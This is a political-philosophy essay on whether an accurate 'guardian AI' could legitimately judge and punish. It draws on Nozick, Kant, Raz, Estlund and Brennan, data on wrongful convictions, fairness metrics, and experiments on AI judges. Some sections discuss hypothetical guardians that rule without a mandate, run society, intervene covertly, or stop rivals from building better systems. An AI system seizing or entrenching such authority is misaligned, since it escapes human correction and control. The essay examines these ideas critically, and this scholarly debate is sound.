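The anarchist will reply that public officials also choose among reasonable procedures, and that someone who dislikes their choice is just as bound by it. If Ana loses a vote on standards of proof by 600 to 400, she lives under a standard that other people preferred. The Kantian has to show that those 600 were also acting for her when they chose it, since they plainly weren't doing so as private individuals.

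### What makes a will public?

This is hard to show for real states, many of which began with conquest. Kant inferred that political society had started in violence, but he held that people must obey the existing legislative power, "be its origin what it may". He denied them any right to rebel, even against abuse they find unbearable, though they may complain and their representatives may refuse some of the government's demands. He also held that the sovereign has a duty to reform the state gradually until it becomes a republic in which the law rules instead of particular persons.

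For Kant, a public authority differs from the strongest gang in how its institutions work, whatever their origins. Law should come from the united will of the people, because a person who makes law for somebody else may wrong him, whereas people who all make the same law for themselves cannot. Ripstein adds that officials act for the people only while they stay within the powers the law gives them, and that beyond those powers they are using force on their own initiative, as anyone might. The dominant agency fails this test because its managers both write the list of approved procedures and enforce it. Kant called a government that both makes and executes the law despotic.

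But suppose the agency reforms by setting up an elected legislature and separate courts, and gives Ana a vote. On Kant's view, she would then clearly have to obey it. Its strength would no longer determine what it could do to her, but it would still have become the public authority by being stronger than its rivals.

The idea of a united will is also easy to abuse. Kant denied the vote to servants, apprentices and all women, so Ana would have had no say in the will that was supposed to be partly hers. Later Kantians can drop this exclusion without damaging the rest of the theory, but they still need a way to tell whether what officials call everyone's will really is everyone's. Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* compares three approaches based on people's will and argues that only the one that requires citizens to control the state protects them from domination.

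### A right over Ana in particular

A second objection applies even to a well-run state. *Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons 1999) distinguishes justifying the state from showing that a state is legitimate, which philosophers often try to do with one argument. Justifying the state means answering the anarchist by showing that some kind of state is morally acceptable and better than having none. Showing that a state is legitimate means showing that it has a right to impose duties on particular people and to make them comply. For a follower of Locke, that right depends on what has happened between the state and each person, above all on whether she consented. The same state can therefore be legitimate for the 990 people who signed up and illegitimate for Ana.

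Simmons finds this distinction in Nozick too. A minimal state imposed on a population by force, with few or no consenting clients, would have no more right to enforce justice than a group of its subjects would, even if it protected everybody. The subjects' loyalty could not give it that right either, Simmons points out, because then a state might make itself legitimate through indoctrination.

In a passage Varden quotes, Simmons also objects that Kant never clearly explains why people must leave the state of nature when they could simply respect one another's rights within it. Varden answers with the argument about reasonable procedures. Nobody can enforce rights privately without subjecting someone to an arbitrary choice, so Ana has no natural right to punish that she could keep by withholding her consent, and justification and legitimacy are therefore the same.

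Even if that is correct, Ana might accept that she must live under public law and still object to this particular state. She could offer to set up a new court with her neighbours. Kant argues that she has a duty to join the people she can't avoid dealing with, but it is less clear why she must accept the institutions that most of them have already built without her.

### A guardian AI without a mandate

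Kant, Ripstein and Varden do not discuss AI in these works, but their argument extends readily to a guardian AI. Suppose such a system convicts one innocent person in ten million, far fewer than any human court. Without a public mandate, it would still be a private judge, with no more authority over Ben than Ana has. Kant considered a human version of this case, the claim that autocracy is the best constitution as long as the monarch has the judgment and the will to do right. He replied that this only amounts to saying that the best constitution is the best. The claim describes a good ruler but does not show that the ruler's subjects are citizens. Anyone who thinks that better judgment confers authority will disagree, but would have to explain why Ben's rights should depend on a judge that nobody authorised to act for him.

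A mandate would change the guardian AI's standing, but a single founding vote would not be enough. In Kant's scheme, a legislature makes the law and may depose whoever executes it, so the people's representatives would need the practical ability to replace the AI or take away its powers. Kant also thought the people should judge one another through fellow citizens they choose, as in a jury. Read strictly, this would let the AI gather evidence and carry out sentences but not decide who is guilty. Ripstein's version may allow it to decide guilt too, since it requires only that the court have everyone's authorisation to apply the law.

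Ripstein discusses an old theory that private property rests on an agreement among our ancestors to divide up the earth. Such an agreement could bind later generations only if the ancestors had authority over them, and the theory doesn't explain where that authority came from. Forethought's interstellar guardian, whose code nobody could challenge, has the same problem. Even if everyone alive when the guardian launched had voted for its code, people born centuries later would have little reason to regard it as their own law unless they could amend it.

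## The position that the most accurate judge should decide, including a guardian AI

A Kantian would deny a private judge the right to decide Ben's case even if that judge almost never made a mistake. Someone facing punishment for a robbery he didn't commit would find this hard to accept, because he would rather have the judge who is likely to get it right, whoever appointed it. Many people have concluded more generally that judging better gives someone a claim to decide. Plato wanted philosophers to rule for roughly this reason, and political philosophers now call rule by those who know best *epistocracy*.

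### Raz on following a better judge

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential modern account of how better judgment could create authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that one person normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons she already has by treating the first person's directives as binding than by working out for herself what to do.

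Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* (2016) illustrates the idea with a passenger who has a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation himself but can tell you how. You already have a duty to help, and you will help best by following the doctor's orders, so you should do what he says because he says it.

Ana already has a strong reason not to punish innocent people. Suppose her method convicts 5 of every 100 innocent suspects, and a guardian AI would convict 1 in 1,000. On Raz's thesis, she should treat its verdict as binding rather than as good advice. If she reopened the question whenever they disagreed, she would fall back on her own judgment in the cases where the guardian could have prevented a mistake. Viehoff allows that for some choices, such as romantic ones, deciding for yourself can matter more than deciding correctly. Punishment is a poor candidate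 for this exception because Ben would suffer for Ana's mistakes.

Authority of this kind is piecemeal. If the guardian is far better than Ana at finding out who broke into her house but no better at deciding how long the burglar should be locked up, it has authority over her only on the first question. Raz also requires that she be able to know that the authority is legitimate, which is a separate difficulty.

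The thesis is also about what Ana ought to do, and doesn't by itself show that the guardian may force her to do it. Viehoff leaves coercion aside and distinguishes the claim that people must obey someone because she is an expert from the claim that experts should fill offices whose authority comes from somewhere else. A guardian could be the best candidate for chief judge of a court that Ana already had to obey, and still have no authority over her where no such court exists. Viehoff rejects the first claim for politics, partly because political authority has to bind most citizens to the same person, and citizens with different moral views would pick out different moral experts.

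Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that Raz's thesis supplies the wrong kind of reasons for authority. Suppose your sister-in-law is so good with money that you would always do better by following her instructions. You would be foolish to ignore her, but she can't demand that you obey. Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, defends Raz and argues that expertise can ground political authority, but she adds that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise. A robber's identity usually isn't such an issue, so the guardian's claim is strongest there. The sister-in-law example also differs from Ana's case, because if you ignore your sister-in-law you lose your own money, whereas Ben has some standing to demand that Ana be careful with him.

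### Ben's right to a competent judge

Jason Brennan turned that demand into a right in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). His competence principle says that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, as a result of an incompetent decision or a decision by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. He imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, one that relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and one that convicts a man for being a Muslim. Nobody should enforce their verdicts, even if they are correct. A jury's good work in other trials doesn't justify enforcement either, because the defendant can reply that the jury was careless in his.

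Brennan argued mainly against universal suffrage. He claimed that voters also impose high-stakes decisions on people who can't refuse them, and that an exam to screen out incompetent voters would be less unjust than letting everybody vote.

The right Brennan describes is very close to the procedural right that Nozick considered. In Brennan's version of the tea leaves, a doctor prescribes whatever drug a witch doctor spells out with alphabet soup. The doctor acts wrongly even if the letters spell the right drug. If the principle is sound, a guilty Ben can complain about a bad procedure, and his agency can enforce that complaint for him. But Brennan supports the principle by saying that a careless jury exposes the defendant to undue risk, and he doesn't answer Nozick's earlier question about what a guilty man risks beyond a punishment he deserves.

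The competence principle also supports a guardian AI's claim to decide less than it may seem to, because it rules out incompetent judges without giving the most competent one the right to decide. Brennan calls his premise an "anti-authority tenet" and says it leaves open whether anyone should be a boss at all. If a 5 percent rate of false conviction counts as competent, then Ana is competent, and a guardian with a lower rate can't use the principle against her unless its own arrival made her incompetent.

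### Guardian AIs

In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", somewhat more intelligent than humans, that would watch the whole world and hold back dangerous technologies until people better understood how to build still more advanced minds. It would hand over control to a more intelligent system within 200 years. The physicist Max Tegmark described several guardians in *Life 3.0* (2017). His "benevolent dictator" openly runs society under strict rules, his "gatekeeper" interferes only as much as needed to stop anyone from building another superintelligence, and his "protector god" intervenes so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. The protector god could hardly respect Nozick's right to be shown that a procedure is reliable, since people wouldn't know it was judging them.

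Goertzel's nanny and Tegmark's gatekeeper would be given power in order to prevent disasters, rather than because they judge accurately. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) sets out the argument from better judgment, which is that an AI sees more than people do, has none of their moods and cognitive biases, and has no stake in the outcome. The paper disputes some of this, since training gives an AI biases of its own. Its main objection is that being good at detecting errors doesn't make anyone the legitimate judge of which errors a society should correct.

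Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a much more limited guardian, a superintelligent system with authority over only one domain, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. Rost thinks that Raz offers the most promising route to legitimacy for such a system, and that the appeal to better outcomes is the strongest case for AI government. Both require people to assess the system's performance for themselves, which gets harder as the gap in ability grows.

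### "The best feasible position"

Nozick did not discuss AI, so applying his premises to a guardian AI requires inference from his text. The guardian most affects the third version of his epistemic principle, which lets Ana punish Ben only if she has ascertained his guilt from "the best feasible position". That phrase could mean the best position anyone could reach or the best position Ana could reach.

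Without a guardian, different people are best placed to judge different cases. It might be the agency's detectives in one case and a neighbour who happened to be looking out of the window in another. If a guardian is better placed than anyone else in every case, then under the stricter meaning only the guardian may punish. Everyone keeps the natural right to punish wrongdoers, but anyone except the guardian would do wrong by using it. Nozick put the same condition on punishing people who break the epistemic principle, so only the guardian could permissibly punish them too.

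This monopoly differs from the one Nozick described. Under Nozick's, Ana may resist the dominant agency's mistakes, and she fails only because the agency is stronger. If she resisted the guardian, she would be in the wrong even if she won. The guardian wouldn't need to be strong. Even if it were a program on somebody's desk, with no guards, the dominant agency would have to consult it before punishing anyone. This is an attraction of the position, because it gives the strongest party a reason to defer to someone weaker.

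Under the same rule, the guardian would have to give up its role if somebody built a system with half its error rate. Goertzel's nanny would at least be designed to do that eventually, while Tegmark's gatekeeper is meant to prevent anyone from building such a system.

The stricter meaning forbids too much, however. It would already have prohibited a small town with one part-time detective from punishing anyone if a city somewhere had a better laboratory that could have taken the case. Nozick presented this version of the principle as the least demanding of the three, so he probably didn't want that result.

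On the more lenient reading, Ana must reach the best position that *she* can. If she can put her evidence to the guardian and get an answer in a minute, she hasn't done her best until she asks. Ignoring it would be like refusing to talk to a witness. If the guardian agrees that Ben is guilty, she may act. If it refuses to tell her what it thinks, she may do the best she can without it. So she has a duty to consult the guardian because it is the better judge, but she keeps her right to punish.

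### A method that becomes fifty times worse

The guardian's accuracy also affects Nozick's rule that people must tolerate procedures in the "neighborhood" of their own but may forbid far riskier ones. Suppose the dominant agency convicts 4 percent of the innocent people it judges and Ana convicts 5 percent. The agency decides that her rate is close enough to its own and leaves her alone.

A guardian AI with an error rate of 0.1 percent then takes over. It would wrongly convict one of the same 1,000 people. It bans Ana's method for being fifty times worse than its own, although she still questions her neighbours as she did before. It has nearly as much reason to close the agency's courts, which are forty times worse.

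Whether the guardian may do this depends on how one measures the neighborhood, which Nozick doesn't specify. Three possible rules give different limits on the rate of false conviction that each enforcer has to tolerate:

| Rule | Agency (4%) tolerates up to | Guardian (0.1%) tolerates up to |
|---|---|---|
| Twice one's own rate | 8% | 0.2% |
| Two percentage points above one's own rate | 6% | 2.1% |
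| A fixed limit of 6% for everyone | 6% | 6% |

Ana's 5 percent is acceptable to the agency under all three rules, but the guardian has to accept it only under the fixed limit.

The wording of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* could support either a relative or a fixed standard. The neighborhood is relative, since it depends on one's own procedure. Nozick also mentions the possibility that everyone has a right to the "least dangerous" of the known procedures, which would rule Ana out as soon as anybody did better. But he also says an accused person must submit to a system within "the bounds of reliability and fairness", which sounds like a fixed standard. And Nozick's right to be shown requires evidence that a procedure is reliable and fair, *or* no less so than others in use. Ana could meet the first condition while a better procedure was in use.

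A fixed limit has the advantage that Ana doesn't lose a right because of somebody else's invention. Brennan's principle seems to work this way too, since it requires sufficient competence. But there is a good argument for a relative limit. A surgeon who operated with unwashed hands in 1800 exposed patients to a danger that hardly anyone knew how to avoid. A surgeon who did the same today would be grossly negligent, because the danger is now easy to avoid. Ben could likewise object to a 5 percent chance of a false conviction when a 0.1 percent chance was available.

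That objection seems right, but it concerns what Ana could have done. If the hospital across town had bought all the soap and refused to share it, that hospital would have little standing to complain about the surgeon's unwashed hands. So the example supports a limit that depends on which procedures Ana can actually use, and those may be much worse than the guardian's.

Nozick's ground for prohibition covers only the danger to the innocent, and by that measure a guardian deciding alone is not the least dangerous procedure available. Suppose nobody is punished unless both the guardian and a jury of neighbours convict. This can't punish more innocent people than the guardian would alone, and it will probably punish fewer. If the guardian convicts 0.1 percent of innocent defendants, the jury convicts 5 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, the combined rate is 1 in 20,000. In reality the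 same misleading evidence would sometimes fool both, so the improvement would be smaller, and more guilty people would escape. The guardian's accuracy is therefore a good reason to give it a veto over other people's punishments, but a much weaker reason to let it convict alone.

### When Ana has a guardian of her own

Suppose Ana gets an AI that is as good as the guardian, and it too convicts only one innocent suspect in 1,000. Her accuracy is now within any reasonable neighborhood of the guardian's, and she is in as good a position as anyone to know whether Ben is guilty. If the guardian still bans her from punishing him, it needs a reason other than better judgment.

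The guardian might doubt that she runs her system properly. She chooses which witnesses' testimony goes into it, and she could leave out the one who saw Ben somewhere else that night. This worry is fair, but it applies equally to whoever supplies the guardian's evidence.

The guardian might also fear that her AI could overpower it, which is why Neyman's night-watchman would block certain rival systems. If the only worry is that she might later decide to misuse her AI, Nozick's limit on stopping competitors from growing protects her. But an AI that nobody can reliably control is more like the weapon Nozick describes that can go off without a further decision, so the guardian may have a good case for banning some systems. That danger wouldn't justify banning a program that can weigh evidence but can't fight anyone.

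If the guardian bans those programs too, it keeps Ana's error rate at 5 percent and then cites that rate as its reason for stopping her. The more the guardian bases its authority on accuracy, the harder it is to justify preventing others from becoming more accurate. The people who control the guardian may also benefit from this arrangement. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that enforcement by AI could give unprecedented legal power to the humans who control the systems, and those humans may be no better judges than Ana.

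### Estlund's question

Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) gives the standard reply to the claim that those who know best should rule. He divides the case for epistocracy into three tenets: some political decisions are better than others, some people know better than others which those are, and their knowledge warrants giving them authority. Estlund accepts the first two but rejects the third, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor knows more than her patients, but her right to operate on them comes mainly from their consent.

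Estlund thinks the question can have a satisfactory answer. He argues that nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over others without a justification that every *qualified* point of view could accept. Many mistaken views qualify, but crazy and vicious ones don't, so a racist can't block a law by rejecting equality. Estlund says that even if the pope has direct knowledge of God's will, this doesn't make it permissible to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), an online debate about giving economists or college graduates more political power, he declined to say whether doubts about such experts were well founded. He thought it was enough that a reasonable citizen could have them.

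Ana could therefore be wrong about the guardian and still have an objection that counts. Estlund's requirement also limits Ana, because under it no one has authority by default. To punish Ben, she would need a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view, and her confidence in her own interviews is not enough.

His question is less damaging to Nozick than to Plato, because Nozick's enforcer needn't claim that anyone has a duty to obey it. Someone who knows that a drink is poisoned may knock the glass out of a guest's hand without having any authority over the guest. Similarly, if the guardian has seen footage of Ben in another town at the time of the robbery, it may stop Ana from locking him up, and so may any neighbour who has seen the same footage. It would be strange to make them wait until every reasonable person accepted their credentials. But a right to stop one mistaken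 punishment isn't a general authority to regulate how people punish. A guardian that bans Ana's method in advance and punishes her for using it on any of its clients claims something much closer to that authority, so it does have to explain what makes it boss.

One compromise is to let the more accurate judge advise rather than decide. Rost describes *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial algorithm's estimate of whether an offender would commit further crimes, but not to let it determine the sentence, and required warnings about its limitations. Rost thinks this division works as long as judges can still form their own view of the case. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) takes a more pessimistic view of advice from a much more capable system. It argues that once people consider a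 judgment superintelligent, nobody seems qualified to resist it, and people defer to it blindly.

### What defenders of expertise can answer

The economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund's opponent in that debate, replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfying answer than "because there are more of us". This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that numbers alone confer authority, but Estlund doesn't think that. He grants that majorities rule over minorities, though he argues that under equal suffrage nobody is formally and permanently ruled by particular others. Someone who loses one vote may win the next, whereas Ana would be under the guardian permanently.

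Brennan answered this complaint about permanence by saying that anyone who fails his voter exam can study and take it again. That answer doesn't work for a guardian that uses a relative standard, because no amount of study will get Ana's error rate down to 0.1 percent.

Brennan also points out that democracies already draw lines that reasonable people could reject, such as a voting age of eighteen, which excludes some very capable seventeen-year-olds. He considers this unjust, but much less so than enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries, and he concludes that when every available system is somewhat unjust, we should choose the least unjust one. A defender of the guardian could say that 39 fewer false convictions per 1,000 innocent defendants are worth some loss of acceptability. This argument is serious but weaker than Brennan's, because a careful court that errs 4 percent of the time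 is far more competent than a jury that slept through the trial. *The Democratic Duty to Educate Oneself*, by Bøyum (2018), denies that citizens could reasonably agree on any definition of political competence, which would make voter exams illegitimate. Bøyum keeps the right to competent decisions but derives from it a duty on each voter to become better informed. By analogy, Ana would have a duty to improve her method, but nobody would have a right to take it away.

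Objections to human experts may also be much weaker when the expert is a machine. Sean Donahue, in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular ones don't apply to rule by an AI that is more likely to be correct than any human or group of humans. Estlund's worry about "invidious comparisons" may be one of these. It concerns ranking some citizens above others, and people may not feel insulted if a machine judges evidence better than all of them. Donahue still rejects AI rule, because it would leave a people too little opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together. This seems a stronger reason for people to write their own laws than to do their own detective work. A community that let an accurate machine determine who robbed Ana could still achieve a great deal morally by deciding how to treat the robber.

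The best answer to Estlund comes from Brennan's remark that no reasonable person could object to a voter exam if there were indisputable evidence that it separated competent from incompetent voters. Similarly, doubts about the guardian might stop being qualified once its record was good enough and Ana could examine that record. She would then have no reasonable ground for denying that the guardian is a better judge than she is of whether Ben broke into her house. She could still ask why that should entitle it to make the final decision on how much evidence a conviction needs or what punishment Ben deserves.

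## Can reliability be measured without a choice of values?

The case for a guardian AI assumes that people can tell which judge is the most accurate. If they can do so just by counting mistakes, the guardian's claim to decide rests on a fact that anyone could in principle check. If they must also decide which mistakes matter most, whoever ranks the judges has already imposed a preference on the people who face judgment. Defenders of the most accurate judge therefore need reliability to be measurable without a choice of values. Kantians such as Varden need that choice to be unavoidable at least sometimes, because Varden's argument relies on there being several reasonable procedures, with nothing in natural law to determine which one to use.

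Nozick needs a middle position. His agency must be able to tell that some procedures are far riskier than its own, but he also thought sincere people would disagree about which procedure is best.

### Two kinds of mistake

Nozick begins with the familiar maxims that it is better to let *m* guilty people go free than to punish *n* innocent ones. He reads each maxim as an upper limit on the ratio of *m* to *n*. Someone who accepts ten to one would free ten robbers, but not eleven, to keep one innocent man out of prison. The limit may differ from crime to crime. Anyone who wants a system of punishment must accept a finite limit, because every such system will sometimes punish an innocent person.

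Suppose two methods are applied to the same 1,000 accused people, 800 of whom are guilty. Method A convicts 95 percent of the guilty and 5 percent of the innocent. Method B requires stronger evidence and convicts 70 percent of the guilty and 1 percent of the innocent.

| | Guilty people freed | Innocent people convicted | Guilty freed per innocent convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Method A** | 40 | 10 | 4 |
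| **Method B** | 240 | 2 | 120 |

Nozick's rule is to choose the procedure whose ratio comes closest to your limit without exceeding it. Someone who accepts at most 10 to 1 chooses A, and someone who accepts 150 to 1 chooses B, although they agree about every number in the table. Comparing the procedures by total mistakes, 50 for A and 242 for B, also involves a choice of values, because it treats freeing a robber as exactly as bad as jailing an innocent person.

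But the rule can favor a method that makes more mistakes of both kinds. Suppose method C frees 240 guilty people and convicts 24 innocent ones, both more than A does. Its ratio is exactly 10 to 1, so under the rule, the person with that limit should prefer C to A. A better rule compares how many more guilty people the extra safeguards free with how many innocent people they spare. Moving from A to B frees another 200 guilty people and spares 8 innocent ones, or 25 guilty people freed for each innocent person spared. Someone should therefore choose B if they think a false conviction is more than 25 times as bad as a false acquittal, and A if they think it is less.

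Nozick also considered whether self-interest could settle the matter. Stricter safeguards make it less likely that a court will wrongly punish you, but they also let more criminals go and deter fewer crimes, so you are more likely to become a victim. You would want to tighten the safeguards until the next step added more danger from criminals than it removed from the courts. Suppose that switching from A to B lowers Ana's yearly risk of wrongful imprisonment by 4 in 10,000 and raises her yearly risk of being robbed by 10 in 10,000. She is better off with A if she considers the two equally bad, but with B if she thinks wrongful imprisonment is five times as bad as robbery.

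People weigh these harms differently, so Nozick saw no reason to expect their calculations to agree. Some also think it important in itself that the guilty suffer punishment, and would accept a greater risk to themselves for its sake. He doubted that natural law determines how much weight such views deserve.

### Nozick's roulette

Nozick's ground for prohibition is the danger to the innocent, but procedures can't be ranked only by how often they punish innocent people, as one of his own examples shows. In it, a roulette wheel is spun after each conviction under method A, so that only a tenth of the people convicted are punished. The number of innocent people punished falls from 10 to 1, half as many as under B, but 724 of the 800 guilty people escape. A second spin would cut the number punished in both groups to a tenth again. If only the punishment of innocent people counted, adding a wheel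 would improve any court, and the best court would punish nobody.

The wheel doesn't make A better at telling the guilty from the innocent. About 1.3 percent of the people A punishes are innocent, with or without the wheel. Perhaps reliability should mean the skill of telling them apart, separate from the choice of how much evidence is enough. A and B could be the same investigator using two standards of proof.

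Statisticians have a measure of roughly this kind. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Somebody has to pick the probability above which a person counts as high-risk, and the review describes that choice as normative, not empirical. Researchers therefore often compare tools by the *area under the curve*, which summarises how well a tool separates defendants who reoffend or miss court from those who don't, across all possible thresholds. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One survey of six American pretrial tools found scores between 0.64 and 0.73.

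But a court has to use a particular threshold. Suppose two systems have their thresholds set so that each convicts 1 percent of the innocent, and the first catches 70 percent of the guilty while the second catches 50 percent. With thresholds set so that each convicts 20 percent of the innocent, the first catches 90 percent of the guilty and the second 99 percent. The second may well have the larger area, but anyone who refuses to convict more than 1 percent of innocent people should choose the first, because the area includes results at thresholds this person would never use.

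### Groups with different guilt rates

The best method also depends on how many of the accused are guilty. If only 200 of the 1,000 people were guilty, A would free 10 guilty people and convict 40 innocent ones, while B would free 60 and convict 8. Moving from A to B would free fewer than two more guilty people for each innocent person spared. Someone who considers a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal would switch from A to B just because the police had started to accuse more innocent people.

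A further problem arises when a court judges two groups whose guilt rates differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied tools that predict reoffending, but the algebra applies equally to verdicts. Call the share of convicted people who are guilty the court's *precision*, and the share of guilty people it convicts its *detection rate*. If *p* is the share of the accused who are guilty, then:

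false conviction rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

Suppose that precision and detection are both 80 percent for two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people are guilty. The court convicts 400 of them and 100 of the 500 innocent people, so its false conviction rate is 20 percent. In the second group, 200 people are guilty. The court convicts 160 of them and 40 of the 800 innocent people, so its false conviction rate is 5 percent. A convicted person is equally likely to be guilty in either group, but an innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to be convicted.

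With good enough evidence, the court could instead lower the first group's false conviction rate to 5 percent while still catching 80 percent of its guilty members. Then about 6 percent of the people it convicted in the first group would be innocent, compared with 20 percent in the second, and convicted people in the second group would be the ones with grounds to complain. *The Impossibility of "Fairness"* (2017) reports that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also showed that such measures can't all be equal across groups unless the guilt rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

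Forcing error rates to be equal can harm one group without helping the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example in which 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of another will test positive for whatever the system predicts. With one threshold for everyone, the system wrongly flags 26.7 percent of the first group's negatives and 9.3 percent of the second's. Lowering the second group's threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 raises its rate to 26.9 percent, nearly equal to the first group's. In a court, this would mean convicting people in the second group on weaker evidence without making any innocent person in the first group safer.

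*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that gaps in false positive rates are therefore a poor sign of bias. A group's rate can fall because predictions about it got worse, or because the group now includes more people who were never going to reoffend. In the example above, if the police brought in another 500 innocent people from the first group and the court cleared them all, the group's false conviction rate would halve to 10 percent, but the same 100 innocent people would still be in prison. An agency could therefore improve its record by accusing more people on flimsy grounds.

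This problem is less serious for a very accurate judge. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) finds that many models can meet several fairness criteria at once if people tolerate small differences between groups, and that better predictions make this easier. If a guardian AI had precision and detection rates of 99.9 percent in both groups, innocent people in the first group would still be four times as likely to be falsely convicted as those in the second, but the risks would be only 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 4,000. People would still have to choose between measures, but the choice would make much less difference.

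### How often courts get it wrong

Nozick called it "greatly implausible" to assume we know each procedure's exact error rates. The best figures for real courts are estimates for particular kinds of cases, and they measure different things.

Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027 percent. He divided known exonerations, nearly all for murder or rape, by all felony convictions, most of which nobody re-examines. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, instead studied a group whose cases get close attention. American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004, and 117 of them, or 1.6 percent, were exonerated in proceedings that began by the end of 2004.

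That percentage is too low, because most prisoners who leave death row then serve life sentences, where far fewer people work on their cases and their exoneration rate drops to about an eighth of what it was. Gross and colleagues used survival analysis, a technique common in medical research, to estimate how many prisoners would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed under threat of execution. Their estimate was 4.1 percent after about 21 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.2 percent. They consider this conservative, partly because it counts innocent prisoners who never clear their names as guilty. They also warn that it doesn't apply to other crimes.

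The figure is the share of condemned people who are innocent, whereas Nozick's argument depends on the share of innocent defendants whom courts convict. Calculating that second share would require knowing how many innocent defendants juries acquit. The study also can't show how many murderers go free.

People react differently even to the same estimate. A Japanese study, *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty*, cites earlier work by Wu, which found that the tipping point in support for executions lies between false conviction rates of 1 and 4.1 percent. The Japanese study's experiments test whether people who support the death penalty as retribution respond differently from those who support it for other reasons.

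*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer 2006) estimated the rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. It used 290 criminal trials from four American jurisdictions in which the judge had recorded what verdict he or she would have given. Judge and jury agreed in 77 percent of them. Without assuming that either was right, Spencer fitted a statistical model to the pattern of agreement and to the judges' and jurors' ratings of the evidence. He estimated that about 28 percent of the defendants were not guilty.

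| | Not-guilty defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted | All verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Juries** | 25% | 14% | 17% |
| **Judges** | 37% | 2% | 12% |

These estimates give a real example of the choice between A and B. Judges make fewer mistakes overall but convict more innocent people. Among 1,000 such defendants, juries would convict about 34 fewer innocent people than judges would and acquit about 86 more guilty ones. Anyone who thinks a false conviction is more than about two and a half times as bad as a false acquittal should therefore prefer juries.

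These estimates are uncertain, though. The gap of 12 percentage points in false convictions has a standard error of 10, so it could be due to chance. The trials weren't a random sample, and Spencer warns against generalising from them. His model also assumes that, for a given strength of evidence, judge and jury make their mistakes independently. If a lying witness fools both, the model may count their shared mistake as a correct verdict.

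Spencer also had to decide whether a correct verdict is one that matches what the defendant did or one that the evidence in court justified. If Ben robbed Ana but her witnesses never turn up, acquitting him is a mistake in the first sense but correct in the second. The required strength of evidence depends on values too. Spencer quotes Justice Harlan, who wrote in a 1970 Supreme Court case that proof beyond a reasonable doubt rests on "a fundamental value determination of our society".

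### What experiments on AI judges measure

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an imaginary war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges responded to sympathy but not much to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as had a group of law students, and Posner and Saran couldn't get it to act like the judges by changing its instructions.

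Posner and Saran concluded that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did, but that this doesn't settle whether it judged better. People who think a judge should simply apply the rules will say it judged better, while people who think a good judge softens harsh rules will say it judged worse. Posner and Saran think the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what law is.

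In an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a second experiment, about which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got facts or law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. These results are better evidence of skill than those of the first experiment, because getting a fact wrong is a fault under any theory of judging. Posner still resisted the conclusion that AI should take over. He said that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

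Several newer experiments measure how well models agree with people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with human participants on 25 questions about whether conduct was legally reasonable. The models' answers generally followed the human ones, but varied less and were more lenient toward governments and corporations. Whether that leniency is a defect depends on how the law ought to treat corporations, which the participants' answers can't show.

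Agreement can also hide a reasonable minority view. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. On some answers, one examiner read the marking rules differently from the other two. Twenty-two of the models gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority reading. Three leading models agreed with one another much more than the examiners did, but largely because they had converged on the majority's view. Choosing the model that agrees best with a panel will therefore tend to favor one that doesn't reflect the dissenter's view. If Ana were the dissenter, she could fairly object that the test had shown only that the model agreed with her opponents.

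Different models also give different advice on the same cases. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked models whether to break a contract when paying damages would be cheaper than keeping it. One model advised a breach 3.9 percent of the time, while another always did. Rizner and Krzus call choosing a model a normative choice among philosophies of contract law.

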